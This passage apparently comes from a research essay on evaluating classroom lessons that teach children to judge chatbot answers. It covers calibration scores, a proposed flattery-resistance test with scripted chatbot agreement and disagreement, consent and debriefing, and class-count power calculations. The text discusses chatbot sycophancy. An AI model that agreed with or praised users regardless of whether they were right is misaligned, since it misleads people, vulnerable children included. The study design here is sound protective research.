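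The score is harder to interpret when most answers are right. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a pupil who always says 90% averages 0.09. This pupil is calibrated on average but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A pupil who always says 100% averages 0.10, barely worse. One who says 95% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones averages about 0.03. Researchers should report both the overall score and how much surer pupils are of right answers than of wrong ones. Younger children could choose from a few options between "surely wrong" and "surely right" instead of giving percentages.

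### A test of resistance to flattery

None of these tasks shows whether a pupil can resist sycophancy, because every pupil gets the same answer whatever they think. A suitable test would first ask for the pupil's own view. For example, a girl says whether sound travels faster in air or in water, and rates how sure she is from 0 to 100. The computer then randomly decides whether the chatbot agrees or disagrees with her, and the chatbot gives a short reason. Afterwards she rates again how sure she is of her original answer.

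The result is how much her confidence in that answer changes in each of four situations. The invented figures below show three kinds of pupil.

| | Follows the chatbot | Never changes | Weighs the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil right, chatbot agrees | +15 | 0 | +10 |
| Pupil wrong, chatbot agrees | +15 | 0 | 0 |
| Pupil right, chatbot disagrees | −30 | 0 | −5 |
| Pupil wrong, chatbot disagrees | −30 | 0 | −30 |

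Researchers can tell the stubborn pupil from the thoughtful one by looking at all four situations, because the two get the same score when they are wrong and the chatbot agrees. When the chatbot agrees, the change in the thoughtful pupil's confidence is 10 points higher if she is right than if she is wrong. When it disagrees, the difference is 25 points. For the other two pupils, both differences are zero. A good lesson should increase these differences.

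Some questions should get a neutral reply, such as "Thank you for your answer", to show how much ratings change simply because pupils rate the same answer twice. Pupils also need a way to judge the reasons, such as a page of reference material. Otherwise the test would mostly measure what they already knew about sound.

A second part could test whether pupils recognise when a chatbot's agreement is no evidence that they are right. They would first see one chatbot agree with two classmates who had given opposite answers, and see a second chatbot answer the question before hearing anyone's opinion. Pupils who recognise the difference should then be swayed less when the first chatbot agrees with them than when the second does, whereas general distrust of chatbots would reduce the influence of both.

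The test should use prewritten replies rather than a live model, so that adults can vet them first. *I am here for you* (2025) had adolescents read scripted, imaginary conversations between a teenager and two chatbots. One chatbot was warm ("That's super brave of you!") and the other reminded the reader that AI has no feelings, and the adolescents then rated both. This method carries little risk, but judging someone else's conversation differs from being told that you are right, so in the proposed test the scripted replies respond to the pupil's own answer.

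### Consent, harm and debriefing

In a test like this, children hear false statements, and some receive praise for being wrong. In both the Italian and the French research, parents gave consent and the children agreed to take part. For this test, parents should also see the full design beforehand. Researchers can tell the children, truthfully but in less detail, that some of the chatbot's replies will be wrong and that they will find out which ones before they leave. This warning may make all the children a bit more cautious, but it affects the lesson and comparison groups alike, and it is fairer than hiding the errors.

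The questions should be limited to schoolwork. *I am here for you* concerns the appeal of warm chatbots to adolescents, especially socially and emotionally vulnerable ones. That appeal is a good reason not to experiment with praise about friendships, families or bodies. The results should not count towards marks, and children should be able to stop without giving a reason.

At the end, researchers should show each child every false reply next to the correct answer, with an explanation. If the chatbot disputed a child's right answer, they should tell the child plainly that the answer was right and that the computer had chosen its reply at random. People sometimes still believe a claim after it has been corrected, so researchers should ask about the false claims again a week or so later and correct any that children still believe. They could also give parents the list of false replies and correct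 answers.

The flattery test is hard to repeat because the debriefing afterwards is a small lesson about sycophancy. If every pupil took the test twice, the comparison group would also have had that small lesson by the second test. One solution is to test a random half of each class soon after the lesson being evaluated and the other half months later. Classmates will talk about the test, but this should still distort the results less than testing everyone twice.

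Privacy limits what researchers can record, as it did for Clerc and colleagues. Researchers can use a closed test page with scripted replies to record choices, ratings and which sources children open, without collecting private chats.

### What a convincing trial would include

Researchers should assign whole classes at random, since pupils in the same class share a teacher and talk to each other. If classes in a school are likely to swap materials, assigning whole schools is safer.

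The comparison group needs an equally long lesson from equally well-prepared teachers. That lesson could teach pupils to use chatbots for revision, without any practice in judging the answers. If the pupils who did practise judging answers then did better, extra time with chatbots would not explain the difference. In Bihar, English classes served as a similar comparison.

The French test took place two days after the workshop, so pupils may just have remembered what the adults wanted. A convincing trial would test pupils within two weeks and again at least six months later. Both tests should include subjects the lesson didn't cover, because a pupil who has practised on history dates may be no better at judging answers about biology.

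The later test should also use answers from a newer model, to show whether the lesson still helps once the errors it described have disappeared. Good models make few mistakes, so collecting real errors takes many questions. If a model gets 5% of questions wrong, researchers need to ask about 200 to collect ten errors. Inventing errors would be quicker, but they might be easier to spot than real ones.

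Before starting, researchers should publicly register one main outcome, such as d′ on new subjects after six months, because if they test a dozen outcomes, one or two may look good by chance. They should also state the largest drop they would tolerate in how often children accept right answers, since a lesson can raise d′ and still do harm when the AI system is very accurate.

### How many classes?

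A useful lesson may have only a modest effect. An improvement of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 58th percentile. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they expect, known as 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of pupils needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

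This assumes that researchers assign pupils individually. Pupils in the same class tend to get similar scores, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 unrelated pupils. The intraclass correlation is the share of the differences in scores that lies between classes rather than within them. If it is 0.1 and classes have 25 pupils, the number of pupils must rise by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

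That makes about 1,333 pupils, or 54 classes, in each group, so the whole trial would need 108 classes and 2,700 pupils. The trial size depends heavily on the value of 0.1, which is an assumption.

| Intraclass correlation | Multiply by | Classes in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 91 |

A pilot study would give a better estimate of how many classes are needed. Testing pupils before the lesson would reduce the number, because researchers could allow for existing differences. Splitting each class for the flattery test would increase it, but only to about 67 classes per group for each half, because pupils in the same class tend to have similar results.

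The Estonian trial assigned its 36 students individually, so it did not need the extra factor, but it was still far too small. If its lesson had a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial had about a 9% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the effect would have had to be more than 0.9 standard deviations, roughly three times what six hours of classes achieved in Bihar.

A trial with 108 classes is a big undertaking, but the trials in Uganda and Bihar were larger, and the Chinese trial of a lesson on fraud was close to the size needed.
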